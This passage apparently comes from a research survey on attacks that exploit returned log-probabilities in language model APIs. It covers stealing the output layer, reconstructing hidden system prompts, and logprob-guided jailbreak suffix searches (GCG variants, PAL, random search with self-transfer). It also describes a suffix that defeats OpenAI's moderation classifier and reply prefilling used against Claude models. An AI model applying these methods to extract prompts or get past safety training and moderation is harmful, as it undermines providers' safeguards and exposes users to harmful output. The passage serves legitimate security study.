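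GPT-2 Small is the only model for which the recovered dimension was off by more than one. Carlini and colleagues found that its hidden vectors for 10,000 queries covered only 757 of 768 directions at the model's default precision. At 64-bit precision, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reproduced the effect in a toy model by confining the hidden vectors to fewer directions than the model had. The attack measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be fewer than its designers gave it.

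### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the logits of OpenAI's models with the reference-token method. They chose five models available on January 1, 2024, the only production models for which they had permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered dimensions were exactly right.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost for the dimension | Output matrix | Queries and cost for the matrix |
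|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million, $1 | Recovered, error 0.0005 | Under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million, $2 | Recovered, error 0.0007 | Under 40 million, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million, $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million, $200 | Not attempted | Under 400 million, $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million, $800 | Not attempted | Under 400 million, $8,000 (estimate) |

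Carlini and colleagues write in the main text that both attacks worked on all five models, but according to their footnotes, they ran the matrix attack only on ada and babbage and left out the other three to protect the weights. The $2,000 often quoted for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore their estimate based on the model's size. It applies only to the instruct version. Attacking the chat version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, would have cost four times as much.

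The $2,000 figure may well be too high, since Finlayson and colleagues estimated $512 for 4,096 dimensions at the same price per call. For babbage-002, Carlini and colleagues give under 4 million queries for extracting the matrix, the same figure as for finding the dimension. This looks like a misprint, because collecting 1,536 lists of about 100,000 logits each, at four logits per query, would take about 38 million queries.

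Carlini and colleagues also used the logprobs from ada and babbage to determine that both models normalize their hidden vectors with LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, the other common method. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry from a vector before rescaling it, which removes one dimension, but a bias added afterwards usually hides the loss. Subtracting the average logits across all prompts from each prompt's logits cancels that bias, so the measured dimension falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm, as it did for ada and babbage. They expected this result because GPT-3 took most of its design from GPT-2. They couldn't run the test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted those logprobs.

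### A separate estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full lists of log-probabilities from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo between February 1 and 19, 2024. The singular values of the matrix formed from these lists dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The same procedure had found the exact hidden dimension of several small Pythia models.

They nevertheless guessed that the true dimension was 4,096. They argue that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that errors can only make the dimension look larger. A corrupted list is unlikely to be a linear combination of the others, so it probably adds one to the estimate. About 504 corrupted lists would make a model with 4,096 dimensions appear to have 4,600.

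The explanation requires roughly 8% of the lists to be corrupt. The argument from powers of two is also weak, because several models have hidden dimensions that aren't powers of two, including Babbage-002 (1,536), GPT-2 XL (1,600) and some LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A hidden dimension of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without any corrupt lists. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions that Carlini and colleagues found for two other versions of the model but asked them not to publish the numbers, so those unpublished numbers can't settle the question. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than it supports 4,096.

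Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with 4,096 dimensions are about that size. This estimate assumes that their guess about the dimension is right and that the model has typical proportions. They add that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

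### Permission, disclosure and deletion

Carlini and colleagues explain in a blog post that they discovered the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on production APIs. They built a working attack in November and in December notified the providers they knew to be vulnerable. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

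OpenAI, which employed one of the paper's authors, approved the extraction before it began and helped check the results. Carlini and colleagues then deleted all the data. They published the hidden dimensions of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had since retired those models.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that an attacker can recover an approximate output matrix even if the API hides all probabilities. They replaced each logit with the token's rank, from most to least likely, and ran the same decomposition on Pythia-70M. The hidden dimension again appeared as a drop in the singular values.

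In principle, an attacker can recover these rankings from an API that only lets users ban tokens, by noting the top token, banning it, sending the prompt again and repeating. But on Pythia-70M, each ranking had to contain at least about 16,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens before the recovered matrix was closer to the true one than the matrix of a similar, separately trained model was. Collecting 65,000 such rankings, one token at a time, would take about a billion queries and require an API that accepts thousands of bans at once.

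### What a stolen output layer is worth

The output matrix is a small part of a large model, with about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B. It can't generate text without the layers that produce the hidden vectors, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Finlayson and colleagues likewise doubt that knowing the hidden dimension would help a competitor improve its own model. The dimension does roughly indicate the model's size, which OpenAI and Google have kept secret for models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2. An attacker who wants only the dimension doesn't need the matrix, and Ellis and colleagues later estimated the dimension without logit bias.

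Finlayson and colleagues see the extraction as more useful to customers than to competitors. The set of all logit lists that a model can produce depends on its output matrix, so the set can identify the model. In one test, an output from a Pythia-70M checkpoint (a copy saved during training) fitted that checkpoint's set but not the sets of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer could use this to find out whether a company is reselling someone else's model, or whether a provider has changed its own. If the logits for a prompt change but still fit the old set, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the layers. If they no longer fit, the output matrix has changed.

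The matrix would be far more useful to an attacker if it helped recover the layers below it. An attacker who has the matrix can calculate the model's hidden vector for any prompt, up to the same unknown transformation. But the layers that produce this vector are nonlinear, so their outputs don't have to be linear combinations of one another. Carlini and colleagues write that a single nonlinear step is enough to break the attack. They know of no way to overcome this and think a direct extension to the whole model is unlikely.

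Khilar argues that the missing information may not be in the outputs. In a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions, 87.5% of the first weight matrix in the layer below could vary without changing any logit. Much of this freedom comes from the setup, because the inputs to that layer varied in only 8 of the 64 directions, and weights acting on unused directions have no effect. Khilar doesn't prove a similar limit for real transformers.

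Researchers have recovered inner weights when they had much more access than an API provides. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked a feed-forward block, a nonlinear component of each transformer layer, in small image classifiers. They sent 8,193 chosen inputs to the block, measured how the slope of its output changed, and recovered the directions of its first-layer weight vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They could feed arbitrary numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, whereas a customer of a language model API can send only tokens and sees the result only after all the layers have processed them. Work on other components is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyzes the recovery of attention weights in a simplified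 setting and has no immediate implications for deployed models.

### Training a copy around the stolen layer

An attacker who can't steal the remaining layers could try to train replacements. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recover the output matrix by singular value decomposition, freeze it, and train new layers until the copy's token probabilities resemble the target's. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. The unknown transformation **G** doesn't prevent the copying, because the new layers can learn hidden vectors that suit the transformed matrix.

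Gharami and colleagues report that the extraction takes fewer than 10,000 queries, but they assume an API that returns exact logits for more than d tokens at a time. Their target was distilGPT-2, a small open model with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each reply would need at least 769 logits, far above OpenAI's limit of 20 logprobs. Through an API with five logprobs and logit bias, collecting 768 full lists would take about 9.6 million queries. Distillation would add more queries, since it uses the target's full logits for every training prompt. Gharami and colleagues justify their assumption by citing the attack on OpenAI's models, and say researchers had demonstrated the $2,000 recovery of gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix.

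The quality of the copy is also hard to judge. Gharami and colleagues emphasize that a copy of the same size as the target had only 7.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. But the target's perplexity was 1,826, about as bad as choosing at random among 1,826 tokens each time. A working model of this kind normally scores below 100, so something was probably wrong with the test. They also report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 15.66 between target and copy. If that is a per-token average in natural-log units, the copy typically gave the target's likely tokens millions of times less probability than the target did.

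Gharami and colleagues don't compare their copies with ones trained without the stolen matrix, so their results can't show whether it helped. Their target, distilGPT-2, would also exaggerate any benefit, because the output matrix gives an attacker nearly half of the model's 81 million weights, compared with 2% in LLaMA 7B.

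## Reconstructing hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

The logprobs that expose a model's output matrix also carry information about the prompt. A company that builds a product on a language model usually places instructions, called a system message, before the user's text. The user can't see this message, but the model's next-token probabilities depend on it as well as on the user's text. Language model inversion is the task of recovering the input text from a model's outputs.

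### Why the probabilities reveal the prompt

A prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most about 960 bits of information. LLaMA 7B's hidden vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits, which is ample room for the whole prompt. A single generated token can convey at most 15 bits.

To test whether next-token probabilities retain information about the prompt, Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages and replaced one word near the start of each with a close synonym. They compared Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities for the two versions. The probabilities of likely tokens became more similar with distance from the changed word. But many bits still differed, mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which rarely appear in generated text.

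Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost always give a transformer different hidden states. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two inputs with the same hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) ext
ends the proof to output distributions, so a complete and exact distribution in principle identifies a single prompt. Output text alone does not, because different prompts can produce the same text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which can both produce the answer "2".

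The proofs don't give an API customer a way to find the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact input, but it reads the model's internal activations, which an API doesn't return.

### Training a model to read the distribution

Morris and colleagues trained a second model, the inverter, to predict the prompt. They started from T5-base, an open model with 222 million parameters that reads one text and writes another. Instead of text, the inverter receives the 32,000 logprobs for the first token after the prompt. It splits this list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, and small networks convert each piece into a vector that T5 can process like a word.

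The training data, Instructions-2M, contains 2.33 million prompts, most of them from a source whose prompts average about 21 words. Morris and colleagues held back 1% for testing. The inverter recovered 26.6% of the test prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2 7B and 23.4% from the chat version. Many other guesses had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, the inverter reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. In a test with personal details, it recovered at least three-quarters of the country names but fewer than 2% of the last names.

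Recovery was much lower on prompts that differed from the training data. For the chat version, it fell to 8.2% on coding requests and 6.6% on human-written requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Asking the base model to repeat its prompt worked better than the inverter. The best of 20 handwritten requests, chosen after the test, recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly. On the chat version, which had instructions not to reveal its prompt, none of the 20 requests recovered any prompts.

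The inverter needs almost the entire distribution. In a smaller experiment, Morris and colleagues measured the overlap between true and recovered prompts with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared word sequences. The score was 38.5 with all 32,000 probabilities and 21.4 with the top 1,000, although these hold 98% of the probability on average. With the top 10 it was 4.6, the same as with only the top one. The 5 to 20 logprobs that commercial APIs typically return are almost useless to this inverter unless the attacker can recover the remaining probabilities with logit bias.

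### Using several steps of the reply

The first token of a reply may reveal little about some parts of the prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, therefore collected logprobs at up to 64 consecutive positions in the reply. They call their method PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences. In one example, the inverter could identify "afraid" in the prompt only when the model's reply reached the word "fear", several steps in.

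Sixteen full lists from Llama 2 would contain 512,000 numbers. PILS shortens them by using the low-rank output, which lets about d logprobs hold the same information as the full list. The attacker picks a reference token r and subtracts its logprob from those of d other tokens. If **w**ᵢ is token i's row in the output matrix, each difference is

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (**w**ᵢ − **w**ᵣ) · **h**

The d differences form a vector equal to the hidden vector multiplied by a fixed d-by-d matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the compression loses no information. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix, because the inverter is trained on the transformed vectors.

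The four-token model from the previous section shows why the choice of tokens matters. For the hidden vector (h₁, h₂) = (1, 2), its tokens A, B, C and D have logits 1, 2, 3 and 0. With D as the reference, the differences for A and C are −h₁ + h₂ = 1 and −h₁ + 2h₂ = 3, which together determine h₁ and h₂. A and B would not be enough, because B's difference is always twice A's. Nazir and colleagues reduce the risk of such redundancy by using d + 100 randomly chosen tokens.

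They also trained a T5-base inverter on Instructions-2M, which took about a week on four GPUs. With a single generation step, it recovered 27.0% of prompts from base Llama 2, almost the same as the 26.6% that Morris and colleagues achieved with full lists. This suggests that the compression loses little or no useful information, and that the gains at longer lengths come from the additional steps.

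Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with the earlier inverter and with output2prompt, a text-only method from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) that uses 64 replies to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts each method recovered exactly.

| Method | Base model, test instructions | Chat model, test instructions | Chat model, coding requests | Chat model, Anthropic data |
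|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 1 step | 26.6 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt, text only | 41.0 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, trained and tested on 16 steps | 44.7 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, tested on 32 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, tested on 64 | Not reported | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The increase from 17% to 60% on coding requests given in the abstract is relative to the text-only method. Compared with the earlier logprob method, the increase is from 8.2% to 60.5%. More than half of this increase came from giving the 16-step inverter 32 steps at test time, with no further training. Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5 can handle the extra steps because it was originally trained on longer sequences. They also point out that models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they reply, so a longer reply exposes more of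 it.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PILS recovered only 32.6% of the test instructions. Nazir and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the model's more robust safety and instruction training. But they trained this inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which may also have lowered the rate.

### What the attack requires and costs

Both methods need the logprobs of thousands of specified tokens, so the API must either return them all or accept logit bias. If it accepts logit bias but doesn't return logprobs, the attacker can find each value by bisection, which takes about 27 queries per token for a precision of one millionth. The table applies this query count to a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, using Nazir and colleagues' estimate that PILS needs about 4,600 logprobs per step. The dollar amounts assume a price of $5 per million calls, as the earlier estimates for full lists did.

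| Method | Logprobs per prompt | Calls with five visible logprobs | Calls by bisection | Cost by bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, 1 step | 100,277 | 25,000 | 2.7 million | $14 |
| PILS, 1 step | 4,600 | 1,150 | 124,000 | $0.62 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 73,600 | 18,400 | 2.0 million | $10 |

These figures leave out the cost of training the inverter, which needs logprobs for about two million known prompts. For an open model, researchers can compute these logprobs on their own machines. For a closed model, collecting 16 steps for each prompt would cost about $184,000 with five visible logprobs and about $20 million by bisection. Rate limits would probably make even the cheaper option impractical, since it would take 37 billion calls.

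An attacker could avoid this cost by training an inverter on an open model and using it on the closed one, but PILS transfers poorly. Nazir and colleagues measured this with token F1, which combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the prompt with the share of prompt tokens that are in the guess. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat scored 84.2 on that model, 47.4 on Llama 2 13B and 37.7 on Mistral 7B Instruct. Output2prompt scored 61.0 on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter relies on details specific to the model it was trained on.

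Token probabilities at later positions are also difficult to recover with logit bias, because the same biases apply to the whole reply. A bias meant to raise a token at the tenth position may also insert it at the second, which changes everything after it. If the API lets users write the beginning of the reply, an attacker can avoid this by sending a new request for each position, with the earlier tokens already filled in.

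None of these logprob results comes from a commercial API. Morris and colleagues simulated one with a local copy of Llama 2. Nazir and colleagues ran their logprob tests on Llama and Mistral models and used GPT-3.5 Turbo only to estimate costs.

### What text alone reveals

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on generated text, but it recovered no prompts exactly. They concluded that a provider could fully protect prompts only by hiding logprobs and setting the temperature to 0. Output2prompt does much better than their text inverter by using 64 replies, sampled at a temperature of 1.5 so that they differ. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, it scored 41.0% on base Llama 2 against 28.5% for the one-step logprob inverter, but 21.1% against 26.6% on the chat version.

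PILS recovered 51.1% on the same chat model, but its 30-point lead over output2prompt overstates the benefit of using probabilities, because PILS had about 70 times as many training prompts. With little training data, text can be more useful than probabilities. When Ye and colleagues gave each method 15,000 training prompts from each of eight datasets, the one-step logprob inverter recovered 0.05% of test prompts exactly and output2prompt recovered 3.99%. Their own method, which uses both text and the target model's weights, recovered 10.43%.

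Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *GPT, But Backwards*. They used the target model's weights to search for the input directly, without a trained inverter, and varied only how much of the output the search could use. The inputs were one to three random tokens, and the target had 33 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of inputs they recovered exactly.

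| Probabilities visible at each position | 1 output token | 25 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7 | 14.8 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 43.8 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 85.7 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 96.2 |

If the reply is long enough, an attacker who has the weights can thus do nearly as well with five logprobs per token as with the full distribution, without using logit bias. The text-only search assumes a temperature of 0, so its 14.8% recovery rate also shows that the protection Morris and colleagues recommended is incomplete. But the search becomes much less reliable on longer inputs. With the full distribution for one output token, it recovered 13.6% of random ten-token inputs. With repeated restarts, it recovered some natural sentences of up to 17 tokens, but it did not exactly recover any of the test texts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal details.

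### System messages and newer models

Hidden system messages are the main proposed target of inversion, but they are harder to recover than the instructions in these tests. On Llama 2 Chat, PILS had a token F1 of 34.1 for system messages from OpenAI's GPT Store, barely above output2prompt's 32.2. Training on 50 further examples raised PILS to 43.7, though this was measured on only 29 messages. Nazir and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training that discourages models from revealing system messages. Training on the short prompts in Instructions-2M probably also prepares PILS poorly for longer system messages.

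The evidence from a commercial API comes from text-only recovery. Zhang and colleagues gave system messages to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and then sent it four ordinary requests, such as one for 16 short sentences describing itself. Output2prompt reached a token F1 of 73.8 on messages that GPT-3.5 had written and 37.6 on real ones from the GPT Store. Zhang and colleagues emphasize cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, which was 89.9 out of 100 for the real messages. That score is less impressive than it looks because, in Morris and colleagues' tests, guesses that shared almost no word sequences with the true prompt still scored 75 to 80.

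A system message can leave traces even in replies that have nothing to do with it. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system message telling it to love a particular animal, then collected 10,000 replies that only continued sequences of numbers. They used the model's weights to search for a system message that made those replies likely. In 18 of 20 attempts, the message they found named the right animal.

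None of these studies tested logprob inversion on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, tested recovering prompts from text alone on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from 2025. They had the model generate text, then trained an inverter on that text with the token order reversed, so that it learned to predict each token from those that follow it. The inverter needs only one reply per prompt.

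Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.8%, compared with 25.4% for output2prompt, on 100 prompts from users' conversations with ChatGPT. These scores can't be the share of prompts fully recovered, because the average token F1 was lower, at 63.6 and 21.0, and every fully recovered prompt would have an F1 of 100. The scores may still be useful for comparing the two methods, but they aren't comparable with the exact-recovery rates in the other studies. When they applied their inverter to replies from GPT-4o, its guesses often kept the prompt's general meaning but much less often its exact wording.

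## Searching for adversarial prompts with returned probabilities

An attacker searching for a jailbreak can use returned logprobs to see whether each change to the prompt helps, even while the model is still refusing. Most of these attacks add a suffix, a string of tokens that often looks meaningless, to a request the model would normally refuse, then change the suffix token by token. The attacker scores each version by the logprob of a target chosen in advance, which can be a whole string or just the first word of a compliant reply.

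### How much one score reveals

If one suffix in a thousand gets past the model's safety training, an attacker who learns only whether the model refused gains about 0.011 bits of information per suffix on average, because the model nearly always refuses. If one suffix in a hundred works, the attacker gains an average of 0.081 bits.

The information in a logprob depends on how much it fluctuates between identical queries. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt 1,000 times through OpenAI's API and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst prompts that they kept during a search typically differed by at least 3. If scores are spread evenly over a range of 3 and the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, one reading carries about

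log₂(3 / (0.068 · √(2πe))) ≈ 3.4 bits

When one suffix in a thousand works, a score based on the target's probability gives as much information as 300 observations of whether the model refused. This comparison somewhat overstates the score's value, because the score measures how likely the target words are, while the attacker wants a harmful reply. A model can begin with the target words and then refuse. A long target also takes several API calls to score.

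### Producing exact strings from GPT-3.5

Many of these attacks build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for models whose weights are available. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising single-token changes, then scores each and keeps the best. Only the shortlisting requires gradients. Hayase and colleagues instead made the shortlist by ranking changes with a small open model on their own machines, then used OpenAI's API to score the shortlisted prompts.

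They set a stricter goal than most jailbreak studies. The model had to produce a particular harmful string word for word at temperature 0. The score was the sum of the logprobs of the string's tokens, which they recovered with logit bias. Because a bias applies to the whole reply, they scored one target token per query and added the earlier target tokens to the prompt each time. For a prompt of p tokens and a target of t tokens, they put the cost at

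p · t + t(t + 1)/2

billed tokens. With a 30-token prompt, a 10-token target costs 355 tokens to score and a 20-token target costs 810, so doubling the target's length more than doubles the cost.

The search keeps a buffer of the best prompts it has found but not yet explored. In each round it takes the best one, generates many variants that differ by one token, and uses the local model to rank them. It sends the highest-ranked variants to the API, and each one that scores better than the worst prompt in the buffer replaces that prompt.

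The buffer also lets the attacker reject weak variants early. Suppose the worst prompt in the buffer scores −20, and the first three target tokens of a new variant have logprobs of −9, −7 and −6. Their sum is already −22, and the remaining tokens can't raise it because logprobs are never positive. The attacker can therefore reject the variant without scoring those tokens. This made the attack about 30% cheaper.

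Hayase and colleagues tried to elicit 574 harmful strings from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, using Mistral 7B as the local model. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents each. The 574 attempts cost $80 in total, about 14 cents per string. Most of the failures involved targets longer than the prompt, and the success rate for the other targets was 97.9%. They then retried 39 of the longer strings with a longer prompt and a higher budget, and elicited all 39 at an average cost of 41 cents each.

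Hayase and colleagues began with a prompt designed to elicit the target string, and for 161 strings (28%) it worked before any search. The search also depended heavily on that prompt. When they began with random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

Hayase and colleagues tested the value of querying the target on open models, using Vicuna 13B as the local model and Vicuna 7B as the target. GCG prompts optimized only on the local model never made the target produce the exact string. With scores from the target, the success rate was 38.8%. The rate reached 79.1% when the local model was identical to the target, so a good local model still helps considerably.

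An attacker can also work without a local model. On Vicuna 7B, a version of the attack that chose token changes at random and relied entirely on the target's scores outperformed the original GCG by about 30%, even though GCG used gradients. Part of the reason is that it searches more efficiently, first trying one change at each position in the suffix and then concentrating on the position where the change helped most.

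The same approach works with scores that aren't token probabilities. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. Hayase and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would lower the sum of these scores for any text. After 2,000 requests, they had a suffix that kept 99.2% of unseen harmful strings from being flagged. Without a suffix, about 34% of the full set had passed.

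### Comparison with a method that sees only text

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar attack in *PAL*. Their local model, Vicuna 7B, supplies gradients as well as a ranking, and they can retrain it during the attack to imitate the target's replies. They also recover missing logprobs by querying once with a logit bias and once without.

Scoring a complete target this way would have used up their budget of 25,000 queries in 21 rounds. They therefore drop a candidate as soon as the model's most likely next token differs from the target's, if another candidate has matched more of the target. This can discard a candidate that would have scored better over the whole string, but it saves enough queries to be worthwhile.

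Sitawarin and colleagues compared PAL with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which uses no logprobs. In TAP, one language model rewrites the request and another judges the replies. Both attacks targeted 50 harmful behaviors, and people judged whether the replies were harmful. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the costs are estimates per successful attack.

| Attack | GPT-3.5-Turbo version | Success rate | Queries | Cost |
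|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0613 | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| PAL, local model unchanged | 0613 | 78% | 1,700 | $0.24 |
| PAL, local model retrained | 0613 | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| TAP | 1106 | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| PAL, local model unchanged | 1106 | 70% | 3,700 | $0.53 |
| PAL, local model retrained | 1106 | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |

PAL made roughly 70 to 210 times as many queries as TAP but cost less, because nearly all its queries requested a single token. This comparison overstates PAL's advantage, because almost 80% of TAP's cost came from using GPT-4 as the judge, whereas the researchers checked PAL's replies by hand and didn't count that work. Without the judge, TAP would have cost about 35 cents per success on the 1106 version, less than half as much as PAL with retraining.

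PAL's lead in success rate on the older version is also uncertain, because the TAP result comes from an earlier study in which people checked only the reply the judge rated highest, while Sitawarin and colleagues checked all of PAL's replies. On the 1106 version, they ran both attacks themselves, and PAL led by 16 percentage points.

The advantage was much larger on Llama 2 7B, which had stronger safety training. With access limited to what OpenAI's API then offered, PAL succeeded on 48% of behaviors and TAP on 4%. A simpler attack that changed tokens at random and used only the target's scores reached 26%, so logprobs helped there even without a local model.

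The results also show that the score is loosely tied to the attacker's goal. On the 1106 version, only 6 of PAL's 37 successes reproduced the target string, and in the other 31 the model complied in different words. Raising the probability of one compliant opening evidently made other compliant replies more likely too.

Both attacks stopped working in their original form in March 2024, when logit bias no longer affected the logprobs OpenAI returned. An attacker could still recover the scores by binary search. A precision of 0.1 would probably be enough to guide the search for adversarial prompts. Narrowing a range of 100 to that width takes about 10 queries per target token, compared with the one query that Hayase and colleagues had usually needed.

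### Scoring only the first word

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used a simpler score that doesn't require logit bias. The attack searches for a suffix that maximizes the logprob of one token, a word of agreement, at the start of the reply. Scoring each suffix takes one query. OpenAI's API returned only the top 20 logprobs, but a suitable prompt was usually enough to bring the chosen word into that list.

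Their attack has up to three parts. A handwritten prompt, the same for every request, instructs the model to comply. Random search then alters a suffix, a few neighboring tokens at a time, to make the target word more likely. For difficult requests, the search starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one, a technique they call self-transfer. On Llama 2 7B, the prompt alone never worked, adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%.

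Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. The table separates the effect of the prompt from that of the search. Search here includes self-transfer for the GPT models and for R2D2 with the general prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Prompt alone | With search |
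|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | General | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | General | 0% | Little improvement |
| GPT-4o | Customized | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | General | 8% | 12% |
| R2D2 | With an example to imitate | 90% | 100% |

The increase in attack success rate from using logprobs ranges from zero on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 68 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo and 100 on Llama 3, and it also depends on the prompt. On R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, search added 4 points to the original prompt's success rate, while switching to a different prompt added 82. Search also achieved little on GPT-4o until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

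The 28 points that search added on GPT-4o understate the value of logprobs, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also used logprobs when they refined the customized prompt by hand. The 68 points that search added on GPT-4 Turbo may overstate it, because a search makes many attempts and some would succeed by chance even if the attacker ignored the scores. The study has no control that tests equally many random suffixes without using logprobs. With a fixed suffix, repetition alone raised the success rate on Claude 3 Haiku from 68% with one attempt to 98% with up to 100.

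The query counts are less complete than the success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per search and up to 10 restarts, although one run was usually enough. On the open models for which they plotted progress, most requests took fewer than 200 steps with self-transfer, and fewer than 10% took 4,000. These figures may not apply to the GPT models, whose fluctuating logprobs made the search less effective.

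Zhang and colleagues later reran the attack and got different results. On GPT-4 Turbo, it succeeded in 54% of cases before the search and 100% after it. On the newer GPT-4.1 mini, the search raised the success rate only from 28% to 56%. A search without logprobs did better on that model, so returned probabilities aren't always the best available guide.

### Reusing suffixes on models that hide logprobs

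Anthropic's API returned no logprobs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude models with suffixes they had found using GPT-4's logprobs. Two of their tests together show how much the suffix added to the handwritten prompt's effect in a single attempt.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt with a suffix found on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% |
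| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% |

On three of the six models, logprobs from one company's API helped to defeat another company's safety training. Hiding its own logprobs therefore doesn't fully protect a provider from logprob-guided search. The suffixes had no effect on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic's API also let users write the beginning of the model's reply, which made the search unnecessary. With that feature and repeated attempts, GPT-4 judged the handwritten prompt successful on every request for all six models, although it wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as successes.

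### Steering the reply directly

Logit bias can also change a reply without any search for a better prompt. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless use of this in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*. They learned one bias for each vocabulary token and added the same biases at every step of the reply. This improved open models' results on mathematics and reasoning tests without changing the models' weights.

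A fixed list of logit biases is imprecise because the ideal correction depends on the text so far. In the analysis by Cohen and colleagues, the maximum loss from using one list throughout a reply grows with the square root of the reply's length. Commercial APIs make the list even less precise by limiting how many tokens it can bias. OpenAI's former limit of 300, which Carlini and colleagues worked with, covers 0.3% of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

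An attacker can use the same control to favor a compliant opening. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, 2026) forced such openings on two open models by manipulating their logits. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. By that measure, the attack succeeded 53.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 21.5% of the time on Qwen2.5 14B.

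However, a GPT model that rated the severity of the replies from 1 to 5 gave average scores of only 1.18 and 1.00. The 1.00 average means that practically every Qwen reply received the lowest rating, including those counted as successes. Qian and colleagues explain that the models often returned to refusing partway through the reply, after the first few words that the attack had forced.

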